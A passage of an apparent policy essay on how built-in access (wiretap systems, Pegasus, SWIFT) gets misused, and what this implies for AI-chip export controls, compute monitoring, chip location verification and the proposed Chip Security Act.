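- An advisory from CISA (2025) and its foreign partners describes overlapping attacks on critical infrastructure in several sectors and continents, so the hackers were not interested only in companies with wiretap systems.

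T-Mobile was subject to the same wiretap law as its competitors but suffered much less damage, so the law alone can't explain the harm to the others.

The hackers also breached several companies' systems for storing wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). Weak security doesn't fully explain what they got, since those records wouldn't exist without the wiretap system. A foreign intelligence service would presumably want to know whose phones the FBI is tapping, because some might belong to its own agents. The government keeps its own wiretap records too. In February 2026 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into a breach of the network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, which held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation (Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a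 ‘Major Incident’*, 2026). The department's notice to Congress did not name a culprit.

It is uncertain whether Salt Typhoon has gone. In December 2024, American officials thought the hackers probably still had access (The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*). Senator Mark Warner later said he believed they were still inside and that government agencies disagreed about whether they were (Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*).

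In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA, which requires phone companies to build in wiretap access, also obliges them to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling. It now holds that the relevant section covers only live interception within a company's switching premises, and it relies on the companies' voluntary commitments for much of the rest. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) responded that the hack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses.

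### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, which needs Israeli export licences to sell it. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Pegasus can infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything. Whoever directs it can then read messages and turn on the microphone. Encryption between phones doesn't protect the messages, because the phone has to decrypt them to display them.

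In January 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the digital rights group Access Now reported traces of NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador, many of them at the news site El Faro. Citizen Lab found a Pegasus customer operating almost exclusively in El Salvador, but could not prove which agency it was. The government denied being a client of NSO.

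If an NSO customer was responsible, an intended user operated the product as designed, but against people it was not supposed to target. Nobody broke in or took over, so securing the system against outsiders would not have prevented this misuse.

Pegasus is a strong example for the tool thesis, since the same software works on a drug trafficker and a reporter, but its design still made misuse easier than it had to be. An employee of an American phone company has to take part in a lawful tap and can ask to see the court order. Pegasus works without the victim's phone company, so the company has no chance to refuse. NSO has also said that Pegasus cannot target American phone numbers. If that is true, NSO can block whole groups of targets, and leaving Salvadoran reporters exposed was partly a design decision, although a country code is much easier to block than a profession.

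### How much of this applies to AI

An intruder has to get into a system and then be able to do something useful there. Built-in access solves the second problem in advance. This is the core of the argument that access built for one user is open to others, and the argument isn't specific to telephones.

AI chips might repeat the Greek sequence, with the capability arriving before the rules. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that report their location or run only with a licence. They want researchers to develop such tools now, because new hardware takes a long time to reach the market, and to let governments and developers decide later whether to use them. This seems reasonable for research, but if manufacturers shipped the functions in every chip before that decision, data centres would be in roughly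 the position of Vodafone Greece in 2003. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless implementation could increase government surveillance, and call for strong protection against tampering and limits on who may see the information.

Thousands of lawful wiretaps take place every year and few intrusions are known, which is a good reason not to judge wiretapping by its scandals. It is a weaker reason to think the risk is small, because we only know about the intrusions that somebody detected. If the Athens intruders hadn't disrupted text messages, they might have gone on listening for years. Small risks also add up in equipment that stays in place for a long time. To take an invented figure, a 2% chance of a serious intrusion each year would mean about a 33% chance of at least one in twenty years.

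The other reply, that these failures show only bad security, is partly right. Weak security explains most of Salt Typhoon, because phone companies keep call records for billing and the intruders could have stolen those without any wiretap law, though not a list of wiretap targets. Built-in access explains much of the Athens case, where the intruders' method depended directly on Ericsson's wiretap software.

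The same test separates existing AI controls from proposed ones. Cloud companies already hold usage records and can close accounts, so an intruder could abuse both today. A duty to report large training runs would mainly put a second copy of some records in a government database, which someone could breach, as happened to the FBI's. Chips that stop working without a fresh licence would give whoever gained control of the licensing a power that no intruder can get from today's chips. The lesson from Athens therefore applies most strongly to new hardware.

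Wiretapping systems are better suited to secretive users, whether their aims are good or bad. CALEA requires taps to be unobtrusive because a suspect who notices one will stop talking, and a spy wants unobtrusive taps for the same reason.

The history of wiretapping is a better guide to AI monitoring and logs than to kill switches, because people notice a shutdown at once, unlike a tap. However, an intruder who gained control of a kill switch could also keep that secret until a crisis made the switch worth using.

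## Export controls and sanctions under changing governments

Governments usually have the legal right to impose export controls and sanctions, whereas most of the people who misused wiretapping systems acted secretly and without permission. The worry is that the current government, or the next one, will use the same powers for something else. An export control forbids companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The government is the principal, and the exporting company is the operator, because it has to check its customers and turn some away. The foreign buyer is the subject.

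### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses. Its *Commerce Control List* describes these products mainly by their technical features. According to USPS's *BIS Export License Requirements*, an exporter whose product is listed compares the entry with a chart of countries, checks for exceptions, and otherwise applies for a licence. A company may therefore need a licence to ship a chip to one country but not to another.

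Other rules depend on the customer. *End-user* rules restrict sales to particular buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List, first published in February 1997, names foreign companies, research institutions and individuals that exporters need a licence to supply with specified products. *End-use* rules restrict what the buyer may do with the product. The bureau's regulation *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for many chips if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial if the buyer is headquartered in China, and with a presumption of approval if it is headquartered in the United States or certain other countries, mostly American allies, and is not majority-owned from China.

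The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a *deemed export* as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States. An employer needs a licence to show an engineer a controlled design if it would need one to send the design to the engineer's home country. The bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* exempt permanent residents, naturalised citizens and refugees, as well as research that scientists would ordinarily publish. For everyone else, the bureau goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Indian engineer who has settled permanently in Britain counts as British. The bureau reasons that working side by side in a laboratory is the most effective way to pass on design secrets. That is plausible, but the rule uses nationality as a proxy for risk, so two engineers with the same job and intentions can need different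 paperwork.

BIS can also require one company to get a licence by writing to it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes such an *"is informed" letter* as a notice of extra licence requirements for specific products going to specific buyers or places. Under the supercomputer regulation, BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the product will end up in one of the restricted uses, and only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct the notice. The notice can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that the letters can cover previously uncontrolled products, and that chip companies received some in 2022, before the general rule on AI chips.

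A notice to the chip designer Nvidia in April 2025 followed this pattern. The government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia later reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reports that its competitor AMD faced a similar restriction on one of its chips. The argument for these letters is speed, since a company could ship many chips while officials drafted a general rule. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to challenge a letter, and outsiders may not learn of it unless the company has to tell its shareholders.

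### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Britain and France responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which military and dual-use exports to control. The group had 41 members at the time, including Russia and Turkey. It cannot bind its members, who apply the agreed lists through their own laws. In 2013 it added rules on *intrusion software*. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts the history of these rules.

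The members defined intrusion software by what it does. It had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and it had to extract data or make a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the technology for developing this software and the products that operate or communicate with it, such as the toolkits companies sell to police forces, but not the software itself.

People who defend computers need much of the same technology. A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and the program has to do roughly what an attacker's would. When BIS proposed an American version of the rules in 2015, it said that commercial tools for testing a network's defences would need licences. Any program that exploited a flaw could also need one if someone sent it abroad or shared it with a foreign national. So many security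 companies and researchers objected that the department withdrew the proposal.

The United States then tried to change the international text, failing in 2016 but succeeding in December 2017. Members narrowed the software rule to products specially designed for command and control of intrusion software, and exempted technology shared to report flaws or respond to attacks. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator told CyberScoop that the earlier controls "could have had a negative impact on legitimate cybersecurity". A member of the American delegation wrote in The Hill that the talks were meant to prevent disruption to internet defences. The Bureau of Industry and Security later introduced its own version, which its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain.

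It is unclear how much research the original rules prevented. Hinck reports security experts' fears and complaints but does not count abandoned projects, and the American proposal never took effect, although the European Union had the controls on its list from 2015. There is some sign that the rules affected the trade they were aimed at. According to Just Security, VUPEN, which sold ways of exploiting unknown flaws, announced that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. But a licence requirement restrains sales only as much as the ministry granting the licences wants it to. Reports continued of European companies selling surveillance toolkits to Middle Eastern dictators, and Pegasus was still used against the Salvadoran journalists even though Israel, which is not a member of Wassenaar, adopts its lists automatically.

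The Wassenaar rules threatened the wrong people without anyone misusing them. The governments wanted to protect dissidents, but they wrote a definition that covered the dissidents' best technical allies. A different government using the same definition would have had the same problem. The rules had a built-in bias because the definition was too coarse. It described what a program does, which reveals little about who is using it or why.

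### SWIFT and the power of a central position

Banks in different countries arrange most payments by messaging each other through SWIFT, a cooperative owned by its member banks. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces how governments turned it into an instrument of security policy. European and American banks set up SWIFT in 1973, largely to avoid depending on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. Each new member made the network more useful to the others, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

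In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT found this much harder to resist because it kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia. For several years SWIFT secretly helped the Treasury trace terrorists' money. Some Europeans later objected on civil-liberties grounds. The European Commission judged the programme important and efficient, though it was not disinterested, since European governments also received the results.

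In January 2012 an American campaign group accused Iran of using SWIFT to finance its nuclear programme. A Senate committee then backed sanctions against SWIFT, and in March the European Union banned SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, a step its chief executive called extraordinary and unprecedented. Getting the banks reconnected became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. When the United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, it threatened SWIFT with sanctions again, but this time the European Union was opposed. SWIFT removed important Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union had SWIFT cut off several Russian banks.

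Farrell and Newman built a general theory on cases like this one. Newcomers to a large network tend to join where most others already are, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with power over a hub can observe what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, and shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result, *weaponized interdependence*, as a condition in which someone can exploit a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

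According to the theory, only a few states can do this, because a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub as well as laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet, where a great deal of traffic runs through American companies. The United States used its laws and intelligence agency to collect that traffic on a huge scale. It had few legal means of ordering technology companies to cut other countries off, and it thought an open internet served its interests, so it mostly did not try. The European Union had SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it acted only when American prodding led its members to agree unanimously.

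If this is right, SWIFT's structure strongly favours a few governments. Disconnection works the same way whoever orders it, but hardly any government can order it. As with the tomato harvester, this may have happened without anyone planning it. The banks wanted cheap and reliable messages, and the choice of where to keep a backup helped determine which government could read them.

The word "only" is too strong, however. Farrell and Newman write that in 2012 the United States might have had difficulty acting against concerted European opposition, since SWIFT is mainly in Europe. In 2018 it prevailed despite the European Union's resistance. The United States arguably had jurisdiction all along, because SWIFT was exposed to American sanctions. But if jurisdiction includes any means of threatening the operator, the theory is nearly circular, because having jurisdiction then means little more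 than being able to coerce.

Observing a hub doesn't require jurisdiction over it. The Salt Typhoon hackers had no legal authority over American phone companies and still read their records. Stolen access is less dependable than a subpoena, because the operator will try to end it and a hacker who shuts people out reveals the intrusion. A more modest version of the claim still holds in both cases, which is that jurisdiction and institutions let a state watch a hub openly for years and keep someone cut off. Few outsiders could do this.

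Farrell and Newman's theory applies only where there is a hub. The oil market lacks one, they argue, because it has enough suppliers that no one can control it from a single point. By the same reasoning, advanced AI chips offer a chokepoint, but open-weight models don't once thousands of people have copied them.

### American controls on AI chips

The American *foreign direct product rule* extends licence requirements to certain foreign goods made with American technology or software, including many chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration used this rule to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's military modernisation, its design of weapons, including nuclear ones, and its use of AI to monitor its own citizens. It added the chips, and computers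 containing them, to the control list and set a presumption of denial for most licence applications.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it had not simply banned sales to the Chinese military because American suppliers often cannot tell whether a product will end up in civilian or military use. China works hard to remove the barriers between its civilian and defence industries. The bureau therefore required licences for some kinds of American help to Chinese chipmakers even where the precise end use could not be known. This is a reasonable response to poor information, but it burdens Chinese hospitals and universities as well as weapons laboratories.

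Chinese companies could still obtain chips through other countries. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo and to any company headquartered in one of them, wherever it operated, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have sorted all countries into tiers and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In April, it had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China, but that summer it promised licences for the chip. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could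 sell China the more powerful H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January 2026 and put the new policy into the regulations. Officials now judge applications for H200-class chips case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. The buyer must screen its remote customers, and the exporter must list those with ties to China and seven other places.

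The latest rule concerns chip rental. A Chinese company that could not import chips could often use them over the internet, in a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters have needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. BIS measures chips by *total processing performance*, and it set the threshold for a data centre at 12 million. A chip just under the limit in the January rule scores almost 21,000, so about 570 of them reach the threshold. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

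The rule treats linked data centres as one and also covers chips whose use changes after export. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many buyers with American headquarters. It removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The rule is already in force, though the public can comment until January 2027.

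The drafting was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Exporters still apply to BIS for the same kind of licence, but the people who decide what the licence is for can change even without an election.

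### Changing aims and the machinery that remains

There is a good case for these controls. Congress authorised them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The threats are more than pretexts. Four Chinese organisations on the Entity List, for example, were involved with supercomputers that American officials believed were used in work on nuclear explosives. Governments also correct their mistakes. The Wassenaar members narrowed a bad definition, and the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allies. Neither correction required rebuilding anything, whereas changing Moses's bridges or a control built into chips would.

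But if a government can easily correct export controls, it can also easily redirect them to other ends. Both the 2022 and January 2026 rules took effect without prior public comment, and the second served partly different ends. In 2022 BIS cited weapons, military planning and surveillance. In 2026 it still cited national security, but it also wanted to preserve American technological superiority, and several of its conditions protected the supply of chips to American customers. The January conditions do not mention the surveillance of Chinese citizens, though they leave existing restrictions on particular uses and buyers in place.

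Governments can also use export controls as something to trade. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List and similar restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) reports. In November it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Rare earths matter for security too, so the bargain may have been sensible. But for a time, a company's freedom to buy American products depended on a negotiation about minerals in which it had no part. China's ability to strike this bargain fits Farrell and Newman's theory, since China too had a chokepoint within its jurisdiction.

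These events are consistent with the tool thesis, whose defenders expect new governments to put old powers to new uses. They might add that the existing powers did not determine the policy, because the same agency tightened controls on sales to China in April 2025 and loosened them within months. Decisions in Washington also shifted the use of SWIFT from tracing terrorists' money to enforcing an Iran policy that Europe rejected.

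Through these changes, governments kept writing rules mainly about countries and corporate parents, even when their stated concern was how chips would be used. They did so because an exporter can usually find out where a customer has its headquarters, but has much more trouble finding out what the customer will do with a chip. The main licence requirement of October 2022 applied to China, so a repressive government elsewhere could buy the same chips for surveillance without needing that licence. These controls suit a government that wants to hold back a rival country better than one that wants to stop a particular abuse.

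Better enforcement will not necessarily change this. Location checks like those envisaged in the Chip Security Act would help against smuggling by showing where a chip is, but they would not show what it is being used for. The controls can also apply directly to models, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad outlasted the administration that wrote it. In May 2026, while the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule was still unsettled, BIS reminded exporters that the requirement remained fully in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes.

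## Compute monitoring

Governments could use compute monitoring to learn some of what they can't learn from export controls about how buyers use their chips. Some methods need only billing records, while others need new software or new parts in the chips. Each gives the principal a different kind of knowledge.

### Customers and owners

The least intrusive method is to ask customers who they are. Banks have to do this to prevent money laundering, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents a lot of compute. In the version Ansari describes, the company checks who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it says it wants the chips for. But the company can't tell whether the stated purpose is true. A customer that one company turns away can also divide its work among several others, none of which sees all of it.

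Chip sellers have a similar problem. Nvidia sells many of its chips to *neoclouds*, newer companies that buy AI chips to rent them out, and it doesn't automatically know who the renters are. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants a list of each neocloud's customers, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates chips. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment.

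A *chip registry* records who owns which chip. It is practical because there are so few chips to register. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A registry shows how much compute each owner could use, but not whether the chips are running. It also goes out of date whenever an owner sells chips without reporting the sale. Smugglers won't report theirs, so a registry works against them only if someone checks that the chips are still where they should be.

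### How much computing a customer does

A cloud company can also add up how much computing power a customer has used. Some laws depend on these totals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so their average speed is lower. If they average 40% of full speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the model over the European threshold of 10²⁵. At 35%, the total is about 0.91 × 10²⁵ and the model is under it. The cloud company knows the chip-hours from its bill but has to estimate the average speed. If the customer had rented half of the chips from another company, each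 company would have seen only about half of the total, well below the threshold.

Ansari reports a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The companies would do this without looking at the customer's data or code.

A meter inside the chip would be more exact. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and software can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against someone trying to cheat. By an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, which would take another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, regulators have to rely largely on what companies tell them. Ansari found that the European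 Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking the compute figures developers report.

### Training or inference

Two customers may use the same total compute, one to train a new model and the other to run a finished one for millions of users. A monitor can often distinguish these uses from outside. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly and draw a lot of power for weeks. Chips running a finished model tend to work in smaller groups and are busier when users are awake.

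Ansari cites classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the processors were. But even 95% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. At a computing centre with 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would catch 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. About five in six of the flagged jobs would therefore be false alarms. At a company where half of the jobs are training runs, only about one flagged job in twenty would be.

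A careful principal would want to investigate a flag before acting on it, perhaps by asking to see the customer's code. The unintrusive method would then lead to an intrusive one, mostly for customers who had done nothing unusual.

The 95% figure also comes from settings where nobody was trying to fool the classifier. According to Ansari, no one has systematically tested these methods against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads a training run over several providers. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In much recent training, a model writes large numbers of answers, a program grades them, and the weights are adjusted based on the grades. Writing the answers is inference, so part of the training run looks like ordinary use.

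Electricity meters are an even cruder monitoring tool. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, a steady 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and financial models can draw power in a similar pattern, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often power data would give a false alarm.

### Where a chip is

A location check goes a step further, because the chip itself has to answer. It works as follows:

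1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The limit would be about 1,000 km if the whole route were glass fibre, in which light is about a third slower, but a cheat might use a faster radio link for part of it, so 1,500 km is the safe figure.

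Suppose the server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't there. It could still be anywhere from Jakarta to Bangkok.

Delays make this limit looser. If a chip is 400 km away by fibre and takes 2 milliseconds to sign, its reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, and the server can conclude only that the chip is within 900 km. An owner can also add delay on purpose, which can make the chip look farther away but never nearer. The check can therefore prove that a chip is close to the server, but not that it is far away. A slow reply might come from a smuggled chip in Shanghai or from a legitimate one in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection, and the principal has to decide which to presume. An export-control agency that worries mainly about smuggling will probably treat missing or slow replies as suspicious. A chip seller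 that wants to keep its customers may well presume that they have an innocent cause.

The server locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so the check depends on how well the key is protected. If smugglers could extract the key and put it in a computer in Singapore, the chip could work in China and still pass.

The precision needed also depends on where the servers are. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is far more precise than needed to distinguish Singapore from China. Ruling out a country is harder near its border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so even a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule China out.

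Enforcing export controls mostly requires checking whether a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be. A few distant servers can often do this without locating the building, and the check reveals nothing about the customer's data or code. A designer who cared about privacy would keep only the yes-or-no result and discard the timings. If the principal keeps the timings and adds nearby servers, repeated checks record when each chip was switched on and roughly where it went. That hardly matters for a huge data centre, which anyone can find on a satellite image, but it matters more for a small organisation with a few chips in an office, especially if the same record contains its name.

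### Companies that monitor their customers

Some cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, build AI models that compete with their customers' models. Such a company could see from its own records that a rival had started an unusually large training run. If the run ended and the rival began reserving chips for inference, a new product would probably be on the way. Contracts and the fear of losing big customers discourage cloud companies from exploiting this information. But a government rule that requires closer monitoring gives them more information about their rivals, unless the rule separates the monitoring staff from the people who build models.

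Chip designers used to lose track of their products after selling them, but this is changing. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to check whether they are in authorised places (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no starting date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

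Nvidia has a good legal reason for all this, since the export rule of November 2026 made the customers of overseas data centres its concern. It also has commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of its terms, because this can be cheaper than buying data centre chips. They point out that a chip company could gain from monitoring that helped keep each product in its intended market. Software that reports where a chip is and what it is connected to would expose these customers as readily as it would smugglers.

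A neocloud can't easily object, because demand for these chips exceeds supply and Nvidia decides who gets them. The customer lists are the most sensitive part, because Nvidia can see from them which of a neocloud's clients are large enough to be worth approaching directly, whatever its reason for wanting the lists. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has used the lists to approach clients, but an outsider would have trouble finding out.

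### The Chip Security Act

The clearest example of a state as principal is the Chip Security Act, an American bill meant to catch smuggled AI chips. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. The details here come from a version that Huizenga (2026) offered in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defence bill.

Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a *chip security mechanism* for every covered AI chip that a company exports, or moves within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must allow someone to verify reliably whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. A timed location check would count, but so would regular inspections of the data centre, or periodic statements from an American-headquartered company that it still has all its chips under secure control.

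The department could demand different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. It might accept a written statement from an American company's data centre in Malaysia but insist on location checks at a Malaysian competitor's next door. It could also accept statements from other companies it judged reliable, but they would have to earn the trust that American companies get largely for being American. Monitoring would then be lighter for some companies than for others, even if everybody applied the rules in good faith.

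The amendment would also allow the department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user. Officials could require information for this record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. They could make companies report chips whose whereabouts they had failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs.

Several clauses are meant to reassure the industry. Nothing in the amendment directs the department to require a kill switch, a *geofence* (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), a physical change to the chip for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully weaken the chip's security. Nor does anything direct it to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. But the amendment does not forbid these measures. The same list preserves all the department's powers under other laws, and another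 part of the amendment lets it require stronger mechanisms after further study. A future official who wanted a kill switch would have to find authority for it elsewhere.

The technology industry nevertheless opposed the bill. Nvidia had argued publicly in 2025 that built-in controls would give hackers a way into its chips and damage trust in American technology. The Athens affair shows why the security worry is serious, although it applies much less to a building inspection than to new functions in a chip. The damage to trust depends on the buyers. A foreign government may reasonably hesitate to run its hospitals' AI systems on chips that report to Washington, and may buy a rival's chips if they are nearly as good. The amendment addresses this by letting the department waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

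Infeasibility was never the industry's strongest argument against tracking. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster has an interest in this account, and Nvidia might have meant only the simpler mechanisms. But the account is easy to believe because less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that its overseas neoclouds would have to use its tracking software.

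The bill has had little trouble in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the version the committee approved in March 2026 would cost the federal government about $12 million up to 2031. That is very little for tracking AI chips around the world, presumably because companies would do most of the work. In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate would include the bill in a package of amendments to its own defence bill.

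Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bill to the final defence package. As of 4 December they had not released the text, so the details could still change. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will very probably become law in some form.

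### Other uses for the same records

If the department builds its record, other parts of the government may want it too. A treasury could use a list of chips and their users to collect a yearly levy on each chip, as a land registry makes it easier to tax land. An intelligence agency could see which foreign ministries, universities and arms makers were acquiring compute, and how quickly. Neither would need to change the chips, because access to the record and a legal basis for using it would be enough.

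The record would cover chips abroad, so most of the people with a reason to complain would be foreigners. American companies could lobby Congress if officials misused the record, but a Malaysian data centre would have to rely on its own government or on Nvidia's interest in keeping it as a customer. The amendment tells officials to work out how the rules can apply in countries that have strict privacy laws or require data to stay inside the country. This allows for flexibility but gives those countries no veto.

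*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warns that careless compute governance could harm privacy and centralise power. One reply is that states already have phone records, bank transfers and cameras, so it is unclear how much danger compute monitoring would add. O'Gara and colleagues take the risk of harmful surveillance seriously, but they also give this reply some support. They note that data-centre AI chips are a tiny share of all chips and that only a few developers work at the frontier, so rules aimed at these chips and developers can leave nearly everyone else alone.

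The reply is convincing for private individuals. Hardly anyone owns a data-centre chip, and a government that wants to know what a dissident is doing will learn far more from the dissident's phone. A cloud company's list of customers is an exception, since it could include a small newspaper or campaign group that rents a few chips.

It is less convincing for organisations. A government couldn't readily learn from phone records that a foreign company is three months into a training run large enough to threaten the lead of the government's own industry, but it might learn this from usage totals. Sastry and colleagues' warning is about power, and a state could gain a good deal of power by monitoring a few dozen companies, without reading any private messages. How much it gained would depend on what it could do with the information, such as refusing export licences or remotely switching off chips,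 though chips that allow this don't yet exist.

### An international body

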